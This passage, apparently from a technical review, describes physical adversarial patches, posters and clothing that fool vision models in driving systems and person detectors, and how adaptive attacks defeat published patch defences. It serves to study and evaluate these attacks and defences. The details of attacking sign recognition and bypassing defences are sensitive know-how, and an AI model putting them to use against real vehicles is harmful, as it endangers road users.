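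The third step is the hardest, because only the anchor view shows what the patch should look like. Many arrangements of blobs would match that one picture, including a patch that floats in front of the sign and would appear in the wrong place from the side. The blobs already on the sign are also too coarse for a fine pattern. The program therefore recolours them and adds many small ones, which it keeps close to the sign's surface. It also compares other views with the original scene and penalises any change outside the patch.

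The researchers tested what each part contributes by removing it. Without the small blobs, the average colour error in the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. Without the rule that keeps the blobs close to the surface, the program overfitted to the anchor view, the only picture it had for comparison. The patch matched that view better, but its depth was less accurate in other views.

Attackers can use such reconstructions too. *R-PGA* (2026), for example, uses 3D Gaussians that respond to changes in light to compute camouflage.

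### The operational envelope

The result of the test is a set of views instead of a single success rate. *AdvScene* calls it the operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here *θ* is one view, described by the camera's direction, lens settings and position relative to the object. Θ is the set of all views considered, and *S*(*θ*) is 1 if the attack works in that view and 0 if it doesn't. The envelope is the set of views in which the attack works.

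Suppose a patch hides a stop sign from any camera that is 10 to 25 m away and within 20 degrees of straight ahead. A car approaching head-on from 40 m is inside this envelope of distances and angles for 15 m, so the patch would succeed in about 38% of pictures taken at equal intervals. Its success rate would be zero for a camera on a pole 30 degrees to the side. The rate depends on where the camera is, but someone who knows the envelope can calculate it for any route and can see that the detector has the last 10 m to find the sign.

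### How the copy compares with printed patches

To check the method, the researchers printed patches meant to make one image classifier give a particular wrong answer. They made patches for seven scenes, three with a road sign and four with an everyday object such as a laptop or a book, and had about 305 pictures per scene on average. For each photograph of a printed patch, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the digital scene from the same place. For comparison, they also used a simpler method, reshaping the flat patch to fit the view and pasting it onto a picture of the digital scene.

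The table gives success rates in per cent. The angle is how far the camera is from facing the object directly.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Patch in the digital scene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
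| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All views | | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The digital scene's prediction of the overall success rate is off by 0.7 points and the flat overlay's by 6.5. The overlay overestimates the attack in two rows of the table and underestimates it in the other six, so its errors partly cancel in the overall rate. Its error reaches 60 points in close views from the side, where it predicts that the attack usually works but the printed patch almost never worked. The mean absolute error, with each row weighted equally, is 19 points for the overlay and 6 for the digital scene.

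Beyond 3 m, the digital scene is also inaccurate. It predicts success rates of 42% and 35%, while the printed patches achieved 25% and 20%. The researchers think this is because the object fills fewer pixels at that distance, so small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more. A tester who relied on the digital scene at that distance would think the vision system more vulnerable than it is, while the overlay would make it seem safer than it is.

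Even a row of the table can hide errors, because it compares rates instead of individual photographs. If the printed patch works in only the first five of ten photographs and the digital one works in only the last five, both rates are 50%, even though their results differ in every photograph.

In the table, at angles over 45 degrees, the printed patch succeeded in 0.2% of views from under 1 m but 66.9% from 1 to 3 m. Distance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps the photographs in the two rows are mostly of different objects, in which case the table does not show how any one patch's success rate changes with distance.

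### Envelopes in 87 scenes

The researchers then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a public collection of everyday objects photographed from all around, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's collection of driving images. They generated 2,457 views of each scene by trying 91 values for each of nine settings, such as distance, height and zoom, with three small random variations of each value.

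The tests changed one setting at a time and mostly kept the others at their anchor-view values. This shows how far a camera can move in each direction before the attack fails, but not what happens when the camera is both farther away and off to the side. Trying every combination would take about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> views, so a tester has to choose which combinations matter.

On CO3D, targeted attacks on classifiers worked best near the anchor view and soon failed as the camera moved away from it. Untargeted and hiding attacks worked over a wider range. Tilting the camera sideways made little difference, since the patch stays the same size and fully visible. Larger patches worked more often, but they still failed from far away and from the side. Round and square patches gave similar results.

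The envelopes in the Waymo scenes were lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way from the anchor view shows the sign more squarely, while moving it the other way shows it more from the edge. The envelopes also differed between the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, so two detectors that look equally vulnerable in the anchor view can fail at different points on the road.

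The Waymo results are less certain than those for CO3D. A car's camera is rarely within 3 m of a road sign, and beyond 3 m the digital scenes overestimated how well the attack worked. The comparison with printed patches also used a classifier and targeted attacks, whereas the Waymo tests used detectors and hiding attacks. The researchers say they concentrate on near and medium distances, where the digital and printed results agreed best, but in the large test they measure distance relative to the anchor view rather than in metres. The shapes of the envelopes are probably more reliable than the success rates.

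The envelopes are narrow partly because the researchers computed each patch from a single view of a single object. When they moved a patch to a scene with another object of the same type, such as a different book, it worked hardly more often than no patch at all. An attacker who optimises a patch over many photographs, as Thys and colleagues did for people, is more likely to make one that works in more than one place.

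### Which parts of the design widened the envelope

The researchers also varied how they computed the patches, then remeasured the envelopes using targeted attacks on CO3D. EOT made by far the biggest difference. Without it, the patches almost never succeeded outside the anchor view. A weak version, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, helped only slightly. A stronger version, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original, greatly widened the envelope. Extending the ranges to rotations of up to 30 degrees and sizes from 0.6 to 1.4 times the original brought no consistent improvement.

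Most of the benefit came from changes in geometry, such as rotation, size and perspective. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and image compression almost never worked from other views, but adding these effects to the geometric changes helped patches work over a wider range of distances.

The other terms mattered much less. The smoothness term helped slightly near the anchor view, and the non-printability score hardly changed the results. A penalty on large pixel values did not noticeably shrink the envelope, so an attacker may be able to make a patch less conspicuous without making it much less effective.

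The large test inserted digital patches into digital scenes without printing them, so unprintable colours did not make a patch less effective. Its result for the non-printability score therefore does not show that an attacker can leave the score out. The test also kept the photographs' original lighting, so it could not show whether optimising for changes in brightness helps a patch keep working from noon to dusk. ALLUDE can vary the lighting, but only in invented streets.

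## From model errors to product failures: traffic signs and driving systems

A driving system rarely acts on a single camera frame. Several processing steps come between the detector and the brakes, and each can cancel an error or prolong it.

Typically, the detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which matches boxes that belong to the same object across successive frames. Some systems also store the signs they have found. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking. If the car only assists a human driver, the driver can also read the sign and overrule the system.

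The tracker is the main reason an error in one frame need not matter. It starts a track after the detector finds an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after the detector misses the object in several consecutive frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings of 4 frames to start a track and 6 to delete it for Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system, and 4 and 40 frames for a tracker from a research paper. At 20 frames a second, a pattern has to hide a sign for 0.3 seconds to delete a track in Apollo and for 2 seconds in the research tracker. If the detector misses the object in half of all frames at random, the chance that it misses the object in all of any six given frames is 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%.

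The errors also have to come at the right distance. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s) that is about 20 m if it brakes hard, at 6 m/s², and about 36 m at a gentler 3.4 m/s². A pattern that hides a stop sign from 45 m to 25 m achieves nothing against the hard-braking car, which can still stop after finding the sign at 25 m.

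### Stop sign attacks on a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues tested whether published hiding attacks could make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 m to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers, and randomly deleted its stop sign detections to match the measured rates. In ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph, no published pattern made the car run the sign, although the most effective one had a 71% success rate against the detector alone.

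That 71% was already a weak result. It is the average share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the patterned sign, with each distance band weighted equally. In the five farthest bands, YOLOv2 never detected the sign, with or without the pattern. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66%, so the pattern added only about 5 points.

Other patterns had a larger effect, but at distances where a car would still have room to detect the sign and stop. One reduced YOLOv3's detection rate from 80% to 38% at 20 to 25 m, but at 15 to 20 m the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames. A car travelling at 30 mph needs only about 15 m to stop.

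Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. They optimised each pattern only for distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector could find an ordinary sign. They also sampled sign sizes in proportion to how often an approaching car would record them, whereas earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. A sign's width in pixels, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames in which the sign has roughly size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². A car therefore records four times as many frames per pixel of growth when the sign is 50 pixels wide as when it is 100 pixels wide.

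The results in the table are percentages. Before the redesign, the car never ran the sign in these settings. The comparison leaves out speeds at which the car also ran unaltered signs.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, redesigned | Signs run at 25 mph, redesigned | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method, YOLOv2 | 71 | 88 | 100 | – | – |
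| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53 | 70 | 40 | 100 | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41 | 62 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The 10% required an additional smoothness term. Violations rose by about 70 points on average, while the share of missed frames rose by only about 18 points. The redesigned pattern for YOLOv5 hid the sign in fewer frames than the original pattern for YOLOv2. Yet the car ran the sign every time with the redesigned pattern at 35 mph, and never with the original at 25 mph. A tester therefore can't rank attacks on driving systems by the share of frames in which detection fails.

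The zero results for the original attacks depend partly on how hard the car brakes. When the simulated car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the original FTE pattern made it run the sign at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where these patterns work better.

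The simulation probably also made hiding harder than it really is, because it deleted each detection independently, while misses in real video come in runs. At a miss rate of 60%, the probability of missing six frames in a row is about 5% if the misses are independent, but 60% if the six frames always succeed or fail together.

Stop signs may also be an easy case for the car. Wang and colleagues put a previously published pattern on a simulated pedestrian's shirt, and the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. Their redesigned attack raised this to 82%. They give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of these collisions.

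### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Researchers choose the detector in a simulated car, but *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* describes tests of the sign recognition built into four commercial car models. The team reproduced three published hiding attacks for STOP and 25 mph signs. They could not see inside the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two surrogates, known models that stand in for the unknown one. They then drove towards the signs at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, with three runs per setting, and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign.

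Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in every run, both on the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

These two percentages measure different things. Papers on hiding attacks usually report the share of frames in which a detector misses the object, often using a pattern computed on that same detector. In the commercial test, the patterns had to work on an unknown system and keep the sign off the display for the car's whole approach. Some of the drop would probably occur even if the cars used the same detectors as the original papers.

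Someone who prints a published pattern and sticks it on a sign will probably fail against most of these cars, although tests on bare models had suggested otherwise. The result is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can study a particular car, because nobody computed a pattern against the cars' own models. Three failed runs of a combination are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. Two combinations did work, so commercial systems are not generally immune.

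None of these runs showed what the car would have done next. A sign missing from the display could lead to a violation if the car uses detected signs to control its own speed, but a driver watching the road would still see the sign.

### Why remembering a sign helps against hiding attacks

The researchers found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars used what the researchers call spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position. One correct detection is then enough to defeat a hiding attack, even if the pattern hides the sign in every later frame. Memorisation helps an appearing attack, because one false detection puts a sign in memory and later correct frames do not remove it.

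The paper introduces two metrics for this, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Suppose the system looks for the sign at *k* moments during an approach, and let *a<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if the attack succeeds at moment *t* and 0 if it fails. With memorisation, success over the whole approach amounts to

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{t=1}^{k} a_t, \qquad \text{appearing} = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{k} (1 - a_t)$$

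The first product is 1 only if the attack succeeds at every moment, while the second expression is 1 if it succeeds at any moment. Averaging over many approaches gives the success rate.

If each moment succeeds independently with probability *p*, the averages are *p<sup>k</sup>* and 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With ten moments:

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
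| 99% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | nearly 0% | 65% |

An attack that works 90% of the time on single frames therefore fails in about two out of three approaches if it has to hide a sign, but almost never fails if it has to create one. This calculation exaggerates the difference because it assumes the ten moments are independent. If each attack always worked at all ten moments or at none, both would succeed in 90% of approaches. Real approaches lie between these two cases.

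Because the test speed was low, the test may have underestimated how often a hiding attack would succeed in traffic against the three cars with memorisation. A car takes about 9 seconds to cover 20 m at 5 mph and 1.8 seconds at 25 mph, so the slower car gets five times as many chances to detect the sign.

Memorisation can't explain all the results, because the only car without it was never fooled and the only car that was fooled had it. Poor transfer from the surrogate models is the obvious other explanation, but four cars are too few to separate the two.

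### Posters that a car reads as signs

If memorisation favours appearing attacks, these attacks should work well against commercial cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, using printed posters 60 cm square. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art, with subjects such as pandas, and optimised them so that a YOLOv5 detector detected them as signs. Of 121 people who judged the images, 21% took them for real signs, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

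Ma and colleagues drove two commercial cars past posters designed to be mistaken for a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the posters straight ahead of the car or off to the side, made ten passes per scenario, and moved the car away between passes to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes.

The contrast with 6.7% fits the theory, but other differences between the tests could also explain it. The attack was newer and designed to transfer, the cars may have been different models, and designing a poster gives an attacker more freedom than placing a few stickers on a real sign. Ma and colleagues also don't report any test passes with an ordinary poster, so we don't know how often the cars detect false signs without an attack. Still, ten passes per scenario are much stronger evidence that a product can fail than three failed attack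 runs are that a product is safe.

A driving system may also display a false sign without stopping for it. In a simulator, Ma and colleagues ran a driving system past their stop sign poster and three older attacks designed to make a false sign appear, ten times each. The car stopped every time for the new poster and never for the older ones. They attribute the difference mainly to the distance at which the patterns are detected. In outdoor video, YOLOv3 recognised one of the older patterns only from about 15 m, but the new one from as far as 30 m. One false detection may be enough to put a sign in the system's memory, but it must happen early enough for the car to respond.

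### What closed-loop tests add

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what its camera sees next, so an early error can grow or the system can recover from it. Some tests that produce driving scores are not fully closed-loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the first version of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, as closer to an open-loop test. The system plans once from recorded images, and the program follows that plan for a few seconds while the scene does not react to it. The second version adds later images that depend on the first plan. Bench2Drive, which uses the CARLA simulator, is fully closed-loop.

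This affects how much we can conclude from *Off the Rails* (2026), which tested patches on four driving planners with NAVSIM. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, a patch raised the share of cases with an unsafely short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. Dangerous plans became much more common, but because the plans are short and never revised, this result may overstate or understate the number of crashes. A random texture also had a "success rate" of 100% against one planner on one recording but left the collision rate unchanged, so the collision rate was clearly the better measure there.

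Replaying recorded traffic causes another error. *AETHER* (2026) found that such tests systematically attribute collisions to the planner when they are artefacts of the simulation. For instance, a recorded car cannot respond when the tested car ahead of it slows down for a good reason. Many appearing attacks aim to make a car slow down, so a tester who replays traffic could easily count crashes that real drivers would avoid.

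### Rules that overrule the model

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on three driving agents, complete programs that researchers had entered in a public competition. They computed each adversarial patch with full knowledge of the agent's vision model but without using its other parts. Patches on the road stopped all three agents. One of them, TCP, stopped in all three trials, but a patch of random noise didn't stop it.

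Patches meant to steer the car off course failed against TCP and another agent, NEAT. The patches changed the model's planned direction, but both agents compare this direction with the next GPS point on their route and steer towards that point if the difference is too large. Even when the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, the cars stayed in their lane. When they disabled the GPS rule, the patch made TCP leave its lane. NEAT still followed its route, probably because its controller, which turns planned points into steering commands, smoothed out the error.

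A short rule can therefore stop an attack that has fooled the model, but only if the resulting error conflicts with the rule. The GPS check did nothing against the stopping patches, because a car that stops in the road is still on its route. By Wong and colleagues' count, the rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town. An attack designed with the rule in mind might still succeed at many of the others. The researchers also switched off the simulator's lighting on the patches because it bleached the colours, so printed patches could fail for reasons unrelated to the agents.

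*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack that misdirects TCP and SimLingo, a newer agent. It uses a display on a moving car in front of the victim instead of a fixed patch on the road. The display keeps the pattern in view and changes it in response to the victim's movements. The failure of a fixed patch was therefore weak evidence that TCP resists steering attacks in general.

### Patterns that stay in view

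In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of keeping a pattern in view. They hid a stop sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on the shirts of simulated pedestrians near a junction. The car never stopped for a false sign when there was only one pedestrian, or when two stood still with half the picture each. When the two walked along with the car, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

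The walking pair stopped the car in 5 of 10 runs with the adversarial flower, 3 of 10 with the unaltered flower, and 1 of 10 with plain shirts. With so few runs, the difference between the two flowers could easily be chance (p = 0.65 by Fisher's exact test). The agent's reports also contained more stop signs relative to pedestrians with the unaltered flower than with the adversarial one. The researchers had computed the adversarial pattern on YOLOv5, where it succeeded in 33% of images, compared with 0.7% for the unaltered flower. Little or none of that advantage seems to have transferred to the driving agent.

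The evidence that movement matters is stronger. Across all seven versions of the shirts, the car stopped for a false sign in 19 of 70 runs when the pair walked and in none of 70 when they stood still. Walking kept the shirts in view longer and slowed the car before it reached the junction.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found only one agent among the 27 available, SimLingo, that stopped at stop signs and drove normally without them. A false stop sign would have little effect on the others, but only because they handle real ones badly. The researchers suspect that the competition's scoring is partly responsible. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, which is 0.8 for running a stop sign and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. An agent that runs one stop sign and finishes the route scores 80, while one that stops permanently at a false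 sign a tenth of the way along scores 10. Anyone using this score to measure attacks should also report the individual offences.

### Errors that come and go

Tracking and memory protect systems that use them, but some newer agents plan a path from camera images without a separate list of tracked objects. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two such agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop CARLA tests. They simulated electromagnetic interference, blur from sound waves and digitally added ghost objects, and left the other sensors untouched. Driving scores fell by up to 99%. Some attacks altered the images only at intervals, such as every eleventh step (about every half second), and they found that intermittent errors were enough to cause catastrophic failures.

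These tests clearly show that a driving system does not always compensate for brief errors. However, they used a single 1.1 km route and no printed objects, and blur across a whole image is a cruder disturbance than a patch on a sign.

Tests on a full-size car gave a similar result. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of ordinary disturbance, such as rain, glare and sensor noise, to recorded data. They then fed disturbances into the live sensor streams of a Volkswagen Passat driving itself along a city street. Some disturbances that looked mild on the recordings led to lane departures or collisions, while others that made the model's scores much worse had little visible effect on the driving. If adversarial patterns behave similarly, a manufacturer that tries only the highest-scoring patterns from model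 tests on the track will miss some of the dangerous ones.

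## Testing defences with attacks designed against them

A tracker or a GPS check can correct a vision model's error after the model has made it. Other defences try to prevent the error by removing a suspected patch from the image before the model analyses it, or by weakening the patch's effect inside the model. They are attractive because the model needs little or no retraining. Many do well against existing patches, but they often do much worse when the tester computes a new patch to defeat the defence.

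### Four defences and their assumptions

Computed patches often contain sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, use this to find and suppress them. Their program, LGS, measures how steeply the image changes at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In blocks of 15 by 15 pixels where the average exceeds 0.1, it darkens the pixels:

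$$x_{new} = x\,(1 - \lambda g)$$

Here *x* is the pixel's value, *g* its steepness and λ the strength of the defence. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with a steepness of 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and any pixel with a steepness above about 0.43 turns black. Patches covering 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS raised it back to 70.9%. The defence relies on patches having sharp local changes, so a smooth patch could escape it.

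Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for high entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of pixels with value *i*. A window of a single value has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which all 256 values are equally common has 8 bits. The average entropy of the patches they collected was about 30% higher than that of ordinary photographs. Jedi marks the windows with unusually high entropy, uses a small neural network to complete the outline of the patch, and paints over it with colours from the surroundings.

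Jedi assumes that effective patches need high entropy and that most backgrounds have less, but forests and busy streets can have high entropy too. On indoor images of people, Jedi raised a detector's average precision under attack from 39.6% to 88.2%, but only from 12.2% to 28.0% on outdoor images.

*Segment and Complete* (SAC) uses a network trained on images with computed patches, rather than a fixed rule, to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. A second step extends the marks to full squares, which the program blacks out. If the marks are close enough to the true square, this step is guaranteed to cover all of it.

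SAC therefore assumes that a new patch resembles the ones in its training images. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested it on AdvCloak, a kind of patch it had not been trained on, and the detector's AP for people was 4%. After they retrained SAC on a much wider range of patches, still without AdvCloak, AP rose to 71%.

Feature norm clipping (FNC) leaves the image alone and works inside the model. A neural network represents each area of an image by a vector, a list of numbers, and many classifiers average these vectors before choosing a class. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found that a small patch usually produces very long vectors, which dominate the average. FNC shortens any vector *f* that is longer than α times the mean length *m*:

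$$f_{new} = \frac{f}{\|f\|}\,\min(\|f\|,\ \alpha m)$$

Suppose an image has 100 areas, and the vector for each has length 10, except for four under a patch, which have length 40. The mean length is 11.2, so with α = 1.1, FNC cuts the four long vectors to 12.3. The patch's share of the total length falls from 14% to 5%.

Yu and colleagues computed their test patches against the classifier with FNC in place. Accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended classifier. They state that the method assumes the patch is concentrated in a small part of the image.

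### Why old patches make a defence look strong

When a program computes a patch against an undefended model, it adjusts the pixels only to fool that model, so the patch may have sharp edges or high entropy that the attack doesn't need. A defence that looks for these features can remove the patch easily, but the next attacker can compute a patch without them.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested LGS in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, using patches of three sizes that covered about 2% to 4% of the image and were placed only in the corners. The defended classifier's accuracy was 78%, 75% and 71% against patches computed on the classifier alone, but 14%, 5% and 3% against patches computed on the classifier and LGS together. In Yu and colleagues' similar test on another classifier, accuracy was 1.0% with LGS and 0.3% without it.

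LGS still looks good in tests with existing patches. Zheng and colleagues computed 94 patches against 11 undefended detectors and used them to compare nine defences. LGS came fourth, raising the average AP for people from 31% to 72%. A developer who saw only this ranking might reasonably choose LGS, especially as it is much faster than some of the other defences.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

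Some defences resist standard attacks only by scrambling the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the model's output. *BUZz* (2019) describes the history of defences against fully informed attackers as a cat-and-mouse game. One early defence, distillation, trained a new network on the outputs of another. Carlini and Wagner published a successful attack on it in 2016.

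In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a general way to attack such defences, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded image, so the calculated gradient is zero and an ordinary attack makes no progress. BPDA rounds the image as usual when it runs the model, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding had done nothing:

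$$\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=t(x)}$$

where *t* is the defence's processing step and *f* the model. The approximation is often good enough to show the attack which way to change the pixels.

Naseer and colleagues had tested LGS with BPDA and concluded that it was highly resistant, because the attack succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% without a defence. Chiang and colleagues calculated the gradient through the smoothing itself, which gave their attack more accurate information. The two papers' success rates are not directly comparable, because Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, whereas Naseer and colleagues required a particular one. Even so, the later result shows that an attack can take a defence into account and still be too weak to test it properly.

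An adaptive test needs more than one attempt. The tester computes the pattern with the finished defence in place and finds a usable approximation for any step that blocks the gradient. If the defence involves random choices, the tester can average over many of them, as EOT does over camera views. The tester should also check that the new pattern works at least as well as old ones, since a real attacker could use an old patch.

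SAC shows how much a defence's test results can depend on the attack. In its developers' adaptive test, the detector's mAP fell only from 45.0% to 44.0% with SAC, but from 35.2% to 15.9% with LGS, close to the undefended detector's 14.4%. Zheng and colleagues later found SAC easy to bypass with their own adaptive attack. The two tests also used different images and patch positions, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

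Another defence, *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), held up well in Zheng and colleagues' adaptive tests. It looks for areas that have little statistical connection with their surroundings and differ from them in image quality, then uses a large segmentation model to find their exact outline. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance partly to the difficulty of calculating useful gradients through this model. Defences with hidden gradients appeared robust for the same reason, so an attack that approximates the gradients better might defeat PAD.

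PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and in a trial with printed patches it often mistook people for patches. The difference in image quality between a patch and its surroundings may also be a poor clue outdoors, because a camera captures and compresses a printed patch together with the rest of the scene.

Tarchoun and colleagues tested Jedi with patches of limited entropy. These were harder to detect, but they succeeded only 8% of the time against an undefended classifier, compared with 64% for an ordinary patch. The researchers suggest that patches may inherently need high entropy. However, they reduced entropy by merging similar colours through a simple random search, and a better search might find stronger patches.

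Entropy also depends only on how common each pixel value is, regardless of arrangement, so a pattern made of four flat colours has at most 2 bits of entropy. The AdvCaT clothes needed only a few camouflage colours to fool Faster R-CNN. Jedi might still detect such clothes, because shading and camera noise add entropy to real cloth.

### The effect of patch size

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang and colleagues tested FNC on Faster R-CNN against larger patches, increasing the patch's edge length by up to half. For a person whose bounding box is 100 pixels wide and 240 high, the patch grows from 52 to 78 pixels across, and from 11% to 25% of the box. They optimised every patch at 300 by 300 pixels, so the larger ones did not have more pixels to adjust.

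At the usual patch size, the defended detector had an AP of at least 53% against every patch, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. As the patches grew, the defended detector's AP stayed above 60% against those computed without FNC, but fell quickly against those computed with it. At one and a half times the usual edge length, FNC no longer gave any clear benefit against these adaptive patches, which tests using only patches computed without FNC would not have revealed.

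The earlier example with 100 areas suggests why. If the patch covers 25 areas instead of four, the mean vector length rises from 11.2 to 17.5, and FNC cuts the long vectors only to 19.3, so the patch still accounts for 39% of the total length. A large patch raises the limit that FNC uses to suppress it and can also spread its effect over many vectors of moderate length.

Large patches cause a different problem for defences that remove patches. Zheng and colleagues found that larger patches were easier to locate, but detectors did worse after the defences removed them. Blacking out a patch does not restore the part of the person underneath, so even perfect removal of a pattern that covers the whole body would leave little for the detector to recognise.

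### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences with clothing because people can wear a shirt and trousers but can't easily carry a board larger than their body. They optimised the textures on a rendered 3D person and did not require the clothes to look natural.

The nine include LGS, Jedi, SAC and FNC. A fifth is a detector adversarially trained on changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, much smaller than those an outfit makes; PBCAT extends such training to patches. The other four are:

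- IDBD, which looks for high entropy and sharp changes
- APE, which limits unusual features where it detects a patch
- UDF, which adds a specially trained frame to the image
- NAPGuard, a detector trained to find patches

In the rendered tests, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5% for people in clothes with random textures. With adversarial textures, AP was below 6% with every defence. SAC also lowered AP for random textures to 48.5%, perhaps because it blacked out much of the harmless clothing.

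The researchers then printed four textures and had them made into outfits. They had optimised one on the undefended detector, one on the adversarially trained detector, one on the detector with FNC, and the fourth on all three. They filmed two people turning around and took evenly spaced frames. The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5.

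The table gives the physical success rates against Faster R-CNN in per cent, and lower rates are better for the defence. The last column gives AP for the shared outfit in the rendered test, and higher AP is better.

| Defence | Outfit made for undefended model | Made for adversarially trained model | Made for FNC | Shared outfit | Shared outfit, rendered (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 | 0.2 |
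| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 64.8 | 11.1 |
| FNC | 95.3 | 46.9 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 3.7 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 78.9 | 13.3 | 82.8 | 1.2 |
| IDBD | 25.0 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 69.5 | 0.8 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 | 0.6 |
| APE | 92.2 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 94.5 | 0.4 |
| UDF | 72.7 | 71.1 | 33.6 | 81.3 | 1.7 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 83.6 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 17.2 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 | 0.6 |

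The shared outfit succeeded in at least 64.8% of frames against each of the nine defences, and in 96% against the undefended detector. It worked best from the front, where its success rate was above 80% against all nine. Most defences did better from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

Adversarial training shows most clearly why the test has to be adaptive. The trained detector missed the wearer in only 5.5% of frames when the outfit was made for the undefended model, but in 76.6% when the outfit was made for the trained detector itself.

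LGS also resisted the outfit made for the undefended model fairly well, with that outfit succeeding in 28.1% of frames. But the outfit made for the adversarially trained detector succeeded in 78.9%, even though it wasn't optimised against LGS. Zhang and colleagues attacked only adversarial training and FNC directly, so outfits designed for the other seven defences might succeed even more often than the table shows.

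All four outfits have exactly the same physical success rates against SAC and NAPGuard as against the undefended detector, most likely because the defences found no patch to remove. SAC was trained on square patches, which look quite different from clothing that covers most of a body.

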